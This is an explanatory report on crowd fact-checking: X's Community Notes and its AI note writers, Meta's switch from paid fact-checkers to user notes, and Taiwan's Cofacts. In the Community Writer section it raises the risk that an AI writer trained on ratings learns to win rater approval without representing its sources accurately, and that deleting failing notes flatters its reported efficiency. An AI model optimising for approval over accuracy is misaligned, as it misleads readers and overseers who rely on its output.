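Unhelpful notes therefore reduce an account's quota sharply. If the five in the example had stayed undecided, the hit rate would have been 15% and the quota 200. X calculates the rate over both the last 100 notes and the last 14 days, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so an account isn't penalized for writing about posts that hardly anyone saw. An account also can't immediately increase its output to more than five times its recent daily average, and if three of its last five decided notes were unhelpful, its quota drops to five.

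AI accounts face a stricter standard than people do. By Miller and colleagues' figures, 10.4% of human notes with enough ratings to count are rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, for a hit rate (helpful minus unhelpful) of 1.4%. An AI account with that record could propose only about five notes a day.

An account's record also determines which posts its program can see. The smallest of X's four feeds contains about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest contains about 24,000, and a post can be included after a single user asks Grok, X's chatbot, whether it is true. New accounts get only the smallest feed. To use the largest, an account needs a good hit rate and 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over 90 days. The median post is about ten hours old when it reaches the smallest feed and about three hours old when it reaches the largest, so new accounts often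 start writing after much of a post's spread has happened.

### Inside the Community Writer

The largest AI note writer is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built and run through several accounts. They have released its code. It could start working on the fake clip of the health minister when one user replies to the post and asks Grok whether the clip is real, because that request puts the post in the largest feed.

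A program called the Notable Post Model first estimates how likely a post is to end up with a helpful note, using its likes and reposts, the author's history, the language, the post's age and other factors. In June 2026 it passed 17.1% of the posts in the largest feed. This spares raters from reviewing notes on posts that few people will see, but the model also rejected about a quarter of the posts in that feed for which people wrote successful notes.

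Two language models then research the clip. One is Grok 4.20, a general model with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, is a version the team trained further on Community Notes data to write the kind of notes raters have tended to find helpful. Both can search the web and X, look at images and video, and decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or they can't find good sources. Each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks each model's best.

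The draft then goes through several filters, which the team calls rejectors. One, another custom version of Grok, predicts whether raters will approve of the note and is more lenient when more users have requested one. A second compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures to avoid repeating mistakes. The third checks screenshots of the post and the linked pages. If a note says that footage comes from a different event, the linked page has to show that exact footage. For the minister's clip, a news report that only mentions the press conference would not be enough.

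After submitting a note, the Community Writer checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. X supplies these ratings in three groups, by raters' viewpoint. If a note is still undecided after one hour, and again after three, the system may propose a better version. Deletion saves raters' time and protects the account's quota. Deleted notes and notes rated unhelpful both count in the total, but a note rated unhelpful also cancels out a helpful one.

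Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 notes, about 3,600 of which were rated helpful. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones in that period. Its helpful notes received 55% of all views of helpful notes, while its proposals received 22% of all ratings. Its speed contributed to its share of views. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

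The people reporting these results run the system and chose how to measure it. Outsiders can check the shares against X's public data, and DiResta's 55% for September is close to the team's June figure. The efficiency claim needs more care because part of the saving in ratings comes from deletion, since a note deleted after three ratings can't receive any more. The paper also compares the Community Writer with all other AI accounts as a single group, without adjusting for their running costs or the feeds they could use, as its authors acknowledge.

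A deeper problem is that nearly every stage is designed to win raters' approval. The admission test, the choice of posts, CN Grok, two of the filters and the deletion rule all rely on past ratings. Miller and colleagues measure approval, speed and the use of ratings, but not accuracy. Wu and colleagues' check of health notes showed that approval is an imperfect substitute for accuracy. A model trained on ratings could learn to write notes that raters like without representing its sources any better. The screenshot filter works against this, but only for posts with images or video. *World's First AI Community Note*, by Nathan Young, describes a more direct check in an early independent AI note writer he developed, which opens the linked page and has a language model check whether the text supports the note.

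Training on past outcomes may also affect which subjects get notes. A model that predicts helpful notes will tend to skip posts on which the two sides rarely agree.

### How AI notes compare with human notes

Two studies of AI note writers have opposite headline results. Human notes became visible more often than AI notes in one study, but AI notes became visible at twice the rate of human notes in the other.

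*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field test of an AI note writer built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and run on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The study compared the writer's 1,614 published notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. The AI notes were less likely than the human notes to reach Helpful status (13.07% against 18.02%), but also less likely to be rated unhelpful (1.12% against 4.13%), which suggests that many of them were still waiting for a decision.

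Timing explains much of this. X gave the AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write whenever they liked. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and the median was 51 for human notes and 22 for AI notes. X's scoring rule holds back notes with few ratings, so this difference alone can decide whether a note clears the threshold. Under the formula for the core model, two notes that raters like equally, with an average residual of 0.5, would score 0.43 after 51 ratings and 0.36 after 22, so only the first would clear the threshold of 0.40.

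Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. They first analysed individual ratings, on X's scale from 0 to 1, and allowed for differences among raters and among notes. Raters near the political centre gave human notes an average of roughly 0.79 and scored AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker emphasise that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. The averages for all three groups do favour AI notes, but the advantage on the right is too small to help much under a scoring rule that requires support from both sides.

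For the second correction, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, then reran X's algorithm. AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The difference in scores was statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes would have become visible was not. One source of bias remains, because someone who reads two notes on the same post may judge the second using what they learned from the first. The evidence supports a modest preference for these AI notes when timing is equal. Li and Bakker were also testing their own system, but they published its code and its mixed raw results.

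The R Street Institute analyzed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which the 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464. Of the AI notes, 18.0% reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict of helpful or not helpful, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were helpful.

These figures cover notes on different posts. AI accounts choose from feeds of posts that users have already questioned, so the posts tend to be conspicuous and have many potential raters. People write about anything, including cryptocurrency spam. They also wrote 17.6% of their notes about posts they considered accurate, which AI accounts can't do. The human success rate was about 9% across the whole platform, but 18% on the posts that Li and Bakker's writer selected. Much of R Street's twofold gap probably comes from the choice of posts.

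AI accounts may have deleted weak notes before R Street downloaded the data, which would exaggerate the gap further. DiResta, who includes deleted notes, finds that about 9% of notes from X's own AI accounts were rated helpful. That is similar to the share for other leading AI accounts and lower than the share for some of the most prolific human writers. It also matches R Street's figure for people in general, although DiResta's covers a later period.

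R Street's data are more useful for showing what raters dislike. Raters who marked an AI note as not helpful said the post didn't need a note 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Volunteers gave this reason 277,282 times in seven months, and R Street estimates that these ratings took them 6,900 hours. In one case, an AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Raters were less likely to describe AI notes than human notes as biased or speculative.

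The two studies also give reason for caution about AI-written notes on AI-generated content. R Street found that AI accounts tagged posts as manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for people. But in Li and Bakker's test, the AI writer had little or no advantage on some topics, including AI-generated content. It did best on health and conspiracy theories, where established sources exist.

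### A few accounts and a shrinking crowd

Twitter created Community Notes so that users, not the company, would decide which posts needed correcting. In May 2026, Indicator described the people behind the leading AI accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street also wrote that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive accounts, though it said it could not identify those operators. X's paper and code then showed that the company ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. DiResta calculates that the Community Writer's six accounts produced more than 90% of all AI notes in September.

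X's team replies that the Community Writer uses the same public interface, admission checks and quotas as everyone else. The same rules still favour operators with more resources. DiResta points out that many corrections depend on other posts on X, which outside developers have to pay to search but X's engineers can search for free. The quota also applies per account, not per operator. About 40,000 submissions in four weeks is more than 1,400 a day, nearly three times the maximum for one account.

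DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes a bot that drafts notes about rumours in US elections, with a human approving each one. Every note needs a link, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an election official has already announced.

Volunteers had begun to leave before the first AI note appeared. Indicator reported that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note during 2024, and that the number mostly fell in 2025. It later put the decline at 8.4%, although the number writing in Japanese grew. Six months after their first note, 63% of those who started in early 2023 were still active, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

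*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the research behind Indicator's report, examined one possible reason. It compared new authors whose first note scored just above 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. Publication made new authors about 5% more likely to write another note. The effect is small, but the share of notes that became visible fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, so fewer people got this encouragement. AI accounts can write notes but can't rate them, which could lengthen the queue and discourage people further.

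Other data are less discouraging. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* describes ratings and active contributors as roughly flat over the two years to late 2025. R Street found that people wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout its study, and saw no sign that AI was displacing them. Miller and colleagues' June figures imply that everyone other than the Community Writer still proposed close to 60,000 notes in four weeks.

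But fewer human notes seem to be reaching readers. Miller and colleagues report that helpful notes per day rose by 86% between the month before the launch and September 2026. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the September total, everyone else's helpful notes fell by about a sixth. This estimate is rough because the periods don't match exactly, and it doesn't show the cause. AI notes may have reached the same posts first, or the earlier decline may have continued. Either way, AI has added many more helpful notes than were lost from people, but the description of AI writing as purely additional to human work is too generous.

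Human contributors never shared the work very evenly. In 2024 the top 1% of authors wrote nearly a third of all helpful notes, and Taiwan's Cofacts also depends heavily on a few volunteers. Still, several hundred people have different interests and make different mistakes, whereas six accounts that run the same software can share a blind spot and would all stop at once if X lost interest.

Grok may also be drawing people away. A user who doubts the minister's clip can ask the chatbot and get an answer without waiting for raters. Indicator describes research that found statistically significant declines in note requests, contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch. It also cites Renault and colleagues, who found a similar decline in proposed notes and suspect that people use chatbots as a substitute. They say their data don't prove Grok was the cause, and participation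 was weakening anyway.

*Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Contributors had written notes on 15.6% of them, but X displayed a note on only 3.3%. The displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 55 of the 968 appeared before it. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found limited overlap, with 11.2% of the posts in its data attracting a request for a note. So Grok mostly answers questions about posts that have no visible note. It could still reduce the supply of notes if people who are satisfied with its answers don't request or write them. X gets some benefit from the questions by using them as a signal for AI note writers, but Grok's own replies, unlike notes, don't need approval from raters on both sides.

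The main defence of AI note writers is that human raters decide what becomes visible. Keith Coleman, an X executive, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes shows people value them. Miller and colleagues add that human writers remain necessary. In June, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI-proposed note, and people often did best on fast-moving subjects or ones that required a feel for context. On another 42%, only AI had proposed a note. The team takes this to mean that people saw the AI note and had nothing to add. But some may never have seen the post, or might have written a note themselves if the AI had not been first.

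Raters have real power, since no AI account can publish a note without them. But they can only choose among notes already written, and the writer decides which claim to answer and which source to cite. Human control would also weaken if X adopted R Street's proposal to let AI accounts rate notes, even if their ratings counted less than people's.

A larger supply of notes also doesn't help when raters can't agree. In 2026, influential accounts claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, citing screenshots taken while the Associated Press was updating its totals. DiResta reports that the news agency and California's governor disputed the claim, and that both people and AI accounts proposed notes, but none of the notes passed. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that the system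 also missed the vast majority of false claims about that year's midterm elections.

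## Meta's change from paid fact-checkers to user notes

Meta built its user notes system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads from the algorithm that X publishes. In the United States, the notes replaced Meta's programme of paying professional fact-checkers, which began in December 2016. The paid programme still runs elsewhere, often on smaller budgets, and Meta hopes to replace it there too.

### How the paid programme works

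Meta contracts fact-checking organisations to review posts. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) explains that partners must be certified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or belong to its European counterpart. The IFCN examines partners' methods, funding and corrections policies. In January 2025, PolitiFact, then one of ten US partners, reported that Meta had similar arrangements in about 119 countries.

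Suppose the fake clip of the health minister turns up on Facebook in a country where the programme still runs. Meta's software or a user may flag it, or a fact-checker may find it first. After checking the clip, the fact-checker publishes an article and rates the post "Altered". According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, Meta labels posts rated "Altered", "False" or "Partly False" and notifies the people who posted them, who can appeal. Meta may also show the posts to fewer people, stop recommending them and refuse to run them as advertisements.

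Meta's software then uses claim matching to label other posts that make the same claim. According to Meta's own reports to the EU, 49.34 million pieces of content there carried a fact-checking label in 2025 (cited in Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Mündges coordinates the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose members include many of Meta's partners.

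Partners in the programme can't rate opinions or politicians' own statements, and they can't rate an AI-made clip as inauthentic if a label already discloses that AI made it. In an earlier opinion on COVID-19 misinformation, the Oversight Board found that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues, partly because they lacked staff and money.

There is some evidence that the checks they do complete reduce the reach of false stories. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* describes research led by the Paris university Sciences Po. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP for 18 months and collected data on 944 false stories. The team compared stories that AFP checked with similar ones that it left alone. The checked stories went on to reach fewer people, and part of the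 reduction may have come from users' own choices rather than Meta's penalties. The comparison is imperfect because AFP left some stories alone for lack of definitive evidence. Indicator's reporter also has a stake in the subject, having helped set up Meta's programme as head of the IFCN.

### Why Meta ended it in the United States

On 7 January 2025, days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would drop its US fact-checkers. He said they were "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said it expected user notes to be less biased and, eventually, to operate at a larger scale. It began testing them on 18 March. About three weeks later, the first notes appeared in public and the US fact-checking programme closed.

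Zuckerberg offered no evidence of bias, as Indicator and PolitiFact pointed out. In *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers*, PolitiFact also replied that Meta had designed the flags and penalties itself, while fact-checkers only investigated claims. That is a good answer to the charge of censorship but a weaker one to the charge of bias, because fact-checkers choose a few claims from a great many. They could get every verdict right and still check one party more often than the other. PolitiFact says it applies the same scrutiny across the political spectrum. Settling whether the partners were biased would require a record of the claims they checked and those they passed over.

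Meta has a better argument about legitimacy. An accurate verdict does little good if readers distrust the people who wrote it. The Oversight Board cites research in which people trusted notes more than fact-checkers' flags, but also research in which crowds were less accurate than professionals. According to Laprevotte, people preferred notes largely because notes explain why a post is misleading, which a warning flag alone does not. A professional's label with two sentences of explanation might therefore earn much of the same trust.

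Notes also carry no penalty, so a post with a note keeps its full reach and its author gets no strike. The Board considers this easier to reconcile with freedom of expression. A mistaken note does less damage to the author than a mistaken rating did, but an accurate note also does less to stop the minister's clip from spreading. Unlike the paid partners, Meta's contributors can add context to opinions and to anything a politician posts.

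### How Meta's notes have performed

Meta's rules differ from X's in several ways. Meta's public guide, *Community Notes*, says that new contributors can write notes straight away, but their ratings count only after they have submitted ten. A note can have up to 500 characters and must include a link. If Meta's software finds nearly identical posts in the same app, Meta asks contributors whether the note fits those too, and adds it if enough agree. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to admit AI note writers. Contributors may use AI to draft a note, but a person has to submit it.

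The early results were modest. In September 2025, Çıtak (2025) reported figures from Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, showing that more than 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes. Of these, 6% had been published, or about 900 in five months.

A year later, Meta announced that it had more than 1.4 million US contributors, who had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. It is unclear whether the 50,000 figure covers only published notes or all notes written. Mündges takes it to mean published notes. If it covers all notes written, and the publication rate is still 6%, only about 3,000 have been published.

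Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million EU labels. This probably makes Meta's notes look worse than they are, because each note is counted once while every labelled copy of a post is counted separately. Mündges also writes that every copy of a post has to go through the whole process again, which doesn't match Meta's account of how it handles near-identical posts. A comparison with the old US programme is more useful. A Meta spokesperson told Indicator that, on a given day, the company labels twice as many posts with notes as it did with fact-checks, but Mündges knows of no public data on the US programme for checking this.

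More labels don't necessarily mean that the same falsehoods get labeled. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found that 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. AFP's choices aren't a neutral sample of harmful posts, but they provide a similar basis for comparing the two platforms. Meta replied that its system is newer than X's and needs time.

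Unlike X, Meta doesn't publish its ratings, so outsiders can't investigate much further. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release comparable data, but in September 2026 the company still said only, in its guide, that it was working out how best to share information. People can browse the published notes, but Mündges points out that Meta gives no information about the notes that never appeared.

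Notes are visible only in the United States, and Mündges says Meta discourages fact-checkers in other countries from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. A false story from an American publisher can therefore reach readers abroad without a note or a label.

### The Oversight Board's doubts about expansion

Laprevotte wrongly attributes to Meta the view that its system is too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to other countries. Meta supplied the 6% figure, but the doubts come from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, in the March 2026 opinion that Laprevotte cites. The Board wrote that it "neither endorses nor opposes" expansion, since Meta had asked only how to decide which countries to leave out.

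Meta gave the Board a few summary figures in confidence, so the Board relied mostly on research about X. Its first worry was that notes would do too little. One study it cites put the average delay before a note's publication at 26 hours, and another at 65.7 hours. During the riots that followed the 2024 Southport stabbings in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false information posted 1,060 times, and one of those posts received a note.

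The Board's second worry was that notes could themselves do harm, a risk it told Meta to give more weight. Because the bridging algorithm looks for agreement across one main divide, two large groups that distrust each other but share a prejudice against a minority could agree on a hostile note. A government or armed group could also organise raters, and AI agents make it easier to run the accounts this requires. On Meta's apps, a note can still disappear for two weeks after publication, which gives such a campaign time to remove it. Meta said it had detected no organised gaming so far, but the Board replied that it had no data to verify Meta's safeguards.

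The Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce user notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, countries with a history of large disinformation networks, or countries where people can't get online reliably. In repressive states, it said Meta should wait until it has shown that it can protect contributors' identities. It also recommended delays where Meta can't support the local languages, and caution before elections.

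In *Community Notes PAO*, its formal reply, Meta agreed to implement the advice "in part" and to keep the Board informed of its criteria. It did not describe its notes as too slow or too easy to manipulate. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing the notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

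The IFCN accused Meta of disregarding the Board's advice. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, it pointed to arbitrary detentions in Nicaragua, instability in Venezuela and disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador. The Board's warnings, however, were about launching notes in such places, and it wanted Meta to test before any launch. The public can't see notes during the tests, but Nicaraguans must still sign up and rate them, so the risk to their privacy begins before any note is published. Mündges objects that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

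According to Meta's guide, updated in September, the paid fact-checking programme continues during the tests and nothing has changed in other countries. Indicator confirmed that Meta had renewed many of its fact-checking contracts outside the United States to the end of 2026, though often for significantly less money.

### How far notes rely on professional work

Fact-checkers don't generally want Meta to abolish notes. LatamChequea (2025), a network of 48 organisations in 21 countries, told the Oversight Board that it welcomed notes as a complement to other measures but not as a substitute for professional checking. Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, argues that notes work only if contributors have accurate, fact-checked journalism to cite. AFP has a financial interest in this argument because it is one of Meta's paid partners, but X's public data can be used to test it.

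According to Stewart and colleagues, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found that at least 5% of English-language notes on X link to a professional fact-checker, as do 7% of notes with Helpful status. The Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita found that X published 8.3% of all proposed notes, but 12% of those that cited a professional fact-check. Both sets of figures imply that a note citing a fact-checker is about 1.4 times as likely to be published as the average note. The link itself may not be the reason, since fact-checkers tend to choose claims that evidence can settle.

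Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 notes in many languages, written between September 2024 and June 2025. They also found that raters preferred notes that cite professional fact-checkers, but described overall reliance on such sources as "minimal". The Oversight Board cites a study that ranks fact-checking organisations as the third most used reference worldwide. The two findings are compatible because, if most citations are spread across thousands of websites, a source can rank third with only a few per cent of the total.

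About one in fourteen of the English notes that X publishes links directly to a professional fact-checker. Without fact-checkers, these notes would need a different source, which many writers could find in a newspaper or an official document. This is a smaller dependence than fact-checkers sometimes suggest, but it is a minimum because it counts only direct links. A contributor may learn from a fact-check that a clip of a minister is fake and then link to the ministry's recording, or cite a newspaper that repeated the fact-checker's finding.

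Some fact-checkers want a formal role in notes. In a comment to the Oversight Board, the European network proposed a "fast lane" in which Meta would publish certified fact-checkers' notes automatically, give their ratings more weight or have them check one another's notes. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), a study of fact-checkers' views on notes and AI, also covers design recommendations of this kind. A fast lane would shorten the delays, but automatic publication would skip the test of agreement between opposing raters, which Meta gives as the main reason to trust notes.

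### Fact-checkers' income after the change

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) has the best recent figures on fact-checkers' revenue. In February 2026 the network surveyed its certified members, and 141 organisations in 71 countries (77.5%) replied. On average, Meta's programme supplied 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. Grants, some of them public, overtook Meta as the largest source, at 46.2%.

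The survey's average figures for all sources of income add up to about 128%, so they can't be shares of a single total. Each average probably leaves out some organisations that received nothing from that source. Meta's partners also placed their dependence on the company in bands, and their answers give a rough estimate closer to 30% of the average member's revenue. Such an average counts small organisations as much as large ones, so it doesn't measure Meta's share of all the money in the field.

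The risk is spread unevenly. Of the 85 organisations that answered, 32 received more than half of their revenue from Meta, and 18 of those received more than three quarters. Many members received nothing from the company. TikTok also pays fact-checkers, but its average share of revenue fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Both TikTok and YouTube have piloted their own versions of user notes.

22.6% of organisations described their finances as sustainable, while 67.2% called themselves vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. In 2025, 38.3% cut full-time staff. A year earlier, according to Stewart and colleagues, 29% had expected to cut jobs because of Meta's decision. Meta's decision contributed to these problems, as did the US government's closure of its foreign aid agency, USAID, which had supported media in many countries.

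The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from 464 in 2024. According to PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026), 30 outlets stopped publishing in 2025 and 10 new ones opened. The surviving organisations also seem to be covering less. In the IFCN survey, the share that checked climate science claims fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, and the share that checked public health claims from 95.6% to 86.1%. Even so, 62% reported a larger audience.

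AI has not made up for the lost income. More than half of the organisations (53.3%) have built AI tools into their work, most often for research and translation, but 48.9% say high costs are an obstacle. Nearly three quarters expect AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and only 5.8% expect it to play a leading one, down from 12.9% a year earlier. About half call deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge.

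If Meta stopped paying fact-checkers abroad, notes on X would also lose some of their sources. Meta's contracts help fund articles that X's contributors cite, and neither X nor the contributors pay for them. In English, other sources could fill much of the gap. The loss would be more serious in a language with only one fact-checking organisation. Stewart and colleagues point out that if that organisation closed, note writers would have no professional checks to cite.

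Small countries such as Mongolia can be very exposed to Meta's change. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center got most of its revenue from Meta's programme. Meta's notes work in six languages, which do not include Mongolian.

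## Cofacts: volunteer fact-checking on a Taiwanese messaging app

Volunteers in Taiwan write the rebuttals for Cofacts, which has no contract with Meta to lose. People can get a rebuttal by forwarding a suspicious message to a chatbot on LINE, Taiwan's dominant messaging app. The project began in the civic network g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), which has held more than 40 hackathons where people start projects or work on existing ones together. g0v publishes all the resulting code under open licences, so anyone can copy or improve a project without asking its founder.

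About 22 million of Taiwan's 23.4 million people use LINE, according to *A helpful bot*, a series by bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Many rumours circulate there in private groups of relatives, friends or colleagues, where outsiders can't label a message or trace the accounts that spread it. Lee (2022), in *The Bot Fighting Disinformation*, gives the example of a message claiming that gay people from Europe, the US and Africa would marry Taiwanese partners to get free medical care. Billion Lee, who founded Cofacts with the programmer Johnson Liang, thinks the basic problem is that checking a rumour takes a lot of searching, while forwarding it takes a few taps. The answer then stays in one group's chat history while the rumour moves on to the next.

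Liang's first chatbot was meant to close this gap with software alone. It added words such as "debunk" to the user's message and searched the web, according to *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* (Stempeck, 2023), which draws on interviews with both founders in 2022. The top results were as likely to come from content farms as from reliable sources, so the founders added a database where people could write the answers.

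### From a forwarded message to an answer

If the fake clip of the health minister reaches a family group on LINE, a daughter can forward it to the Cofacts chatbot. The bot looks for a match among messages that other users have reported, using automatic transcripts to compare images and videos. If volunteers have already answered a matching message, she gets their replies within seconds.

If there is no match, she can submit the clip to a public database, where any volunteer with a registered username can answer it. One of them finds the original press conference, writes a few sentences and chooses a label, in this case "contains misinformation". The other labels are for correct information, personal opinion and messages that nobody can fact-check. Other volunteers can vote on the reply, comment on it or write a different one. The bot then notifies the people who reported the clip and asks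 whether the reply was helpful. Volunteers can see this feedback and try to write a more convincing reply.

The daughter still has to share the answer with her family. Cofacts encourages volunteers to write as they would to friends and relatives, so that a reply doesn't look out of place in a chat. The family could also add the bot to the group, where it automatically responds to known hoaxes. But according to Lee, it does this only for non-political hoaxes, so it might not respond to a clip about a minister.

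In the month of Stempeck's interviews, more than 500,000 people used the Cofacts website and about 57,000 used its chatbot, so a rebuttal written for one family mostly reached people who were searching the web. According to Cofacts, other chatbots use its database too, including ones from the security company Trend Micro and the caller-identification company Gogolook.

### Competing replies

A Cofacts reply becomes public when its author posts it, without having to meet a threshold of agreement as on X. The bot sends the user all the replies to a message at once, even if they contradict each other. Votes affect the order of the replies, according to *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management* (Chen, 2026), a study of how Cofacts organises and pays for its work. Volunteers need no qualifications, and Cofacts encourages them to cite sources but doesn't require it.

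The founders defend this on principle. Cofacts tells visitors that there is "no omniscient judge" and that everybody can fact-check the fact-checkers. If a message is mainly an opinion, a volunteer can label it as one and link to opposing views instead of giving a verdict. In *Checking Facts by a Bot* (Lee, Boyer and colleagues, 2024), the anthropologist Mei-chun Lee relates the approach to Donna Haraway's idea of "embodied objectivity", roughly that people always know things from a particular position and can be more objective by making that position visible.

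The design also prevents an organised minority from keeping a reply hidden, and it lets accurate answers on divisive subjects appear without waiting for support from both sides. But an organised group could post a false reply, and the bot would deliver it. Cofacts warns its volunteers that results may not always be correct or complete, and it relies on other people to notice a bad reply and answer it.

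That defence works only if enough people are checking. Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, examined 643 reported messages on subjects that professional fact-checkers had also covered. About 61% had only one answer, so a typical user sees one volunteer's view. Of the roughly 250 messages with more than one answer, 28 had answers with conflicting true and false labels.

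Volunteers sometimes check the professionals. In a public work channel archived by g0v (2026), one volunteer questioned an article by MyGoPen, a professional fact-checking company, about discounts for older people in Taichung. According to the article, 359 clinics accepted a card for older residents, but the health bureau's list of clinics offering a subsidy had only 91 names. By the next afternoon, another member had thanked the volunteer for the report and someone named Charles for a very quick response.

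### Accuracy compared with professional sites

Zhao and Naaman compared more than 55,000 Cofacts answers with 2,631 articles from MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center, a non-profit staffed by journalists. To find claims that both Cofacts and the professionals had checked, they compared the text of each message reported to Cofacts with the title and summary of each professional article. They used Jaro-Winkler similarity, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two strings of characters match. They counted a pair as a match if it scored at least 0.6 and the two checks appeared within 45 days of each other.

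This method matched 46.4% of the professional articles but only 2.4% of Cofacts' checks. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the other 97.6%, many of which concern everyday rumours that the professionals never covered. Two native speakers checked 200 pairs and found only two false matches among the 100 that scored above 0.7. But they did not check any pairs that scored between 0.6 and 0.7, a range the study also used.

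To measure accuracy, Zhao and Naaman treated the professionals' verdicts as correct and kept only clear true or false labels. Where a message had several Cofacts replies, they took the majority label. They also removed cases in which the professional article came first, since volunteers could have copied it. This left 321 messages:

| | Professionals said true | Professionals said false |
|---|---|---|
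| Cofacts said true | 12 | 4 |
| Cofacts said false | 0 | 305 |

Cofacts and the professionals agreed on 317 of them, or 98.8%. High agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the messages were false. Someone who answered "false" every time would have agreed with the professionals on 96.3%. The 16 messages that Cofacts called true are a harder test, and the professionals called four of those false.

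Only one of the four cases, about whether voters had to wear masks at polling stations, looks like a real disagreement about a fact. In a case about a church, the two sides gave similar answers but chose different labels. In another, about a haze warning, both were right when they wrote. In the last, the volunteer had confirmed that a medical technology was on the market, while MyGoPen had confirmed that a particular hospital didn't have it. The study gives good reason to trust Cofacts when it calls a widely shared rumour false, but 16 cases are too few to show how far to trust it when it calls one true.

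Seven Taiwanese graduate students also rated checks from 40 matched pairs without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, they found the professionals' articles somewhat more objective (4.16 against 3.79) and more persuasive (4.14 against 3.83), and the volunteers' replies slightly clearer (4.24 against 4.01). The students' ratings may not reflect what older readers would find persuasive.

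### Speed and choice of topics

Zhao and Naaman compared the speed of Cofacts and professional fact-checkers on 879 messages that had no professional answer when someone reported them to Cofacts, but got one later. Cofacts usually answered first, though the paper's counts differ. In the text, they report that Cofacts was faster in 754 cases (86%), but their table of results adds up to 618 cases in which Cofacts was faster (70%), 196 in which both answered on the same day and 65 in which the professionals were faster. The higher figure may include same-day cases in which Cofacts was a few hours ahead.

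The comparison still favours the volunteers because it measures response times from when a user reports the message to Cofacts, and the professionals may not have heard of the claim by then. The professionals were first in 4% of cases where at least one side answered within a day, and in 22% of cases where neither did.

Cofacts volunteers answer fastest when professionals have already checked the claim. The median time to an answer was 17 minutes when a professional article existed before the request, and about 12 hours longer when professionals never covered the claim. Professionals may avoid the harder claims, so this difference doesn't measure how much time their articles save. But in 454 of 897 matched cases with an existing article, the volunteer simply linked to MyGoPen or the Taiwan FactCheck Center. Both are partners in Meta's paid programme, so Cofacts could suffer indirectly if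 Meta ended it.

Billion Lee told Stempeck that Cofacts tries to stay only minutes or even seconds behind a rumour. The bot can do that with a repeated message, but volunteers can't reliably do it with a new one. When Zhao and Naaman's figures for all volunteers are combined, about 14% of replies came within an hour of the request and 44% came more than a day after it. Some of the late replies may have been to messages that already had an answer.

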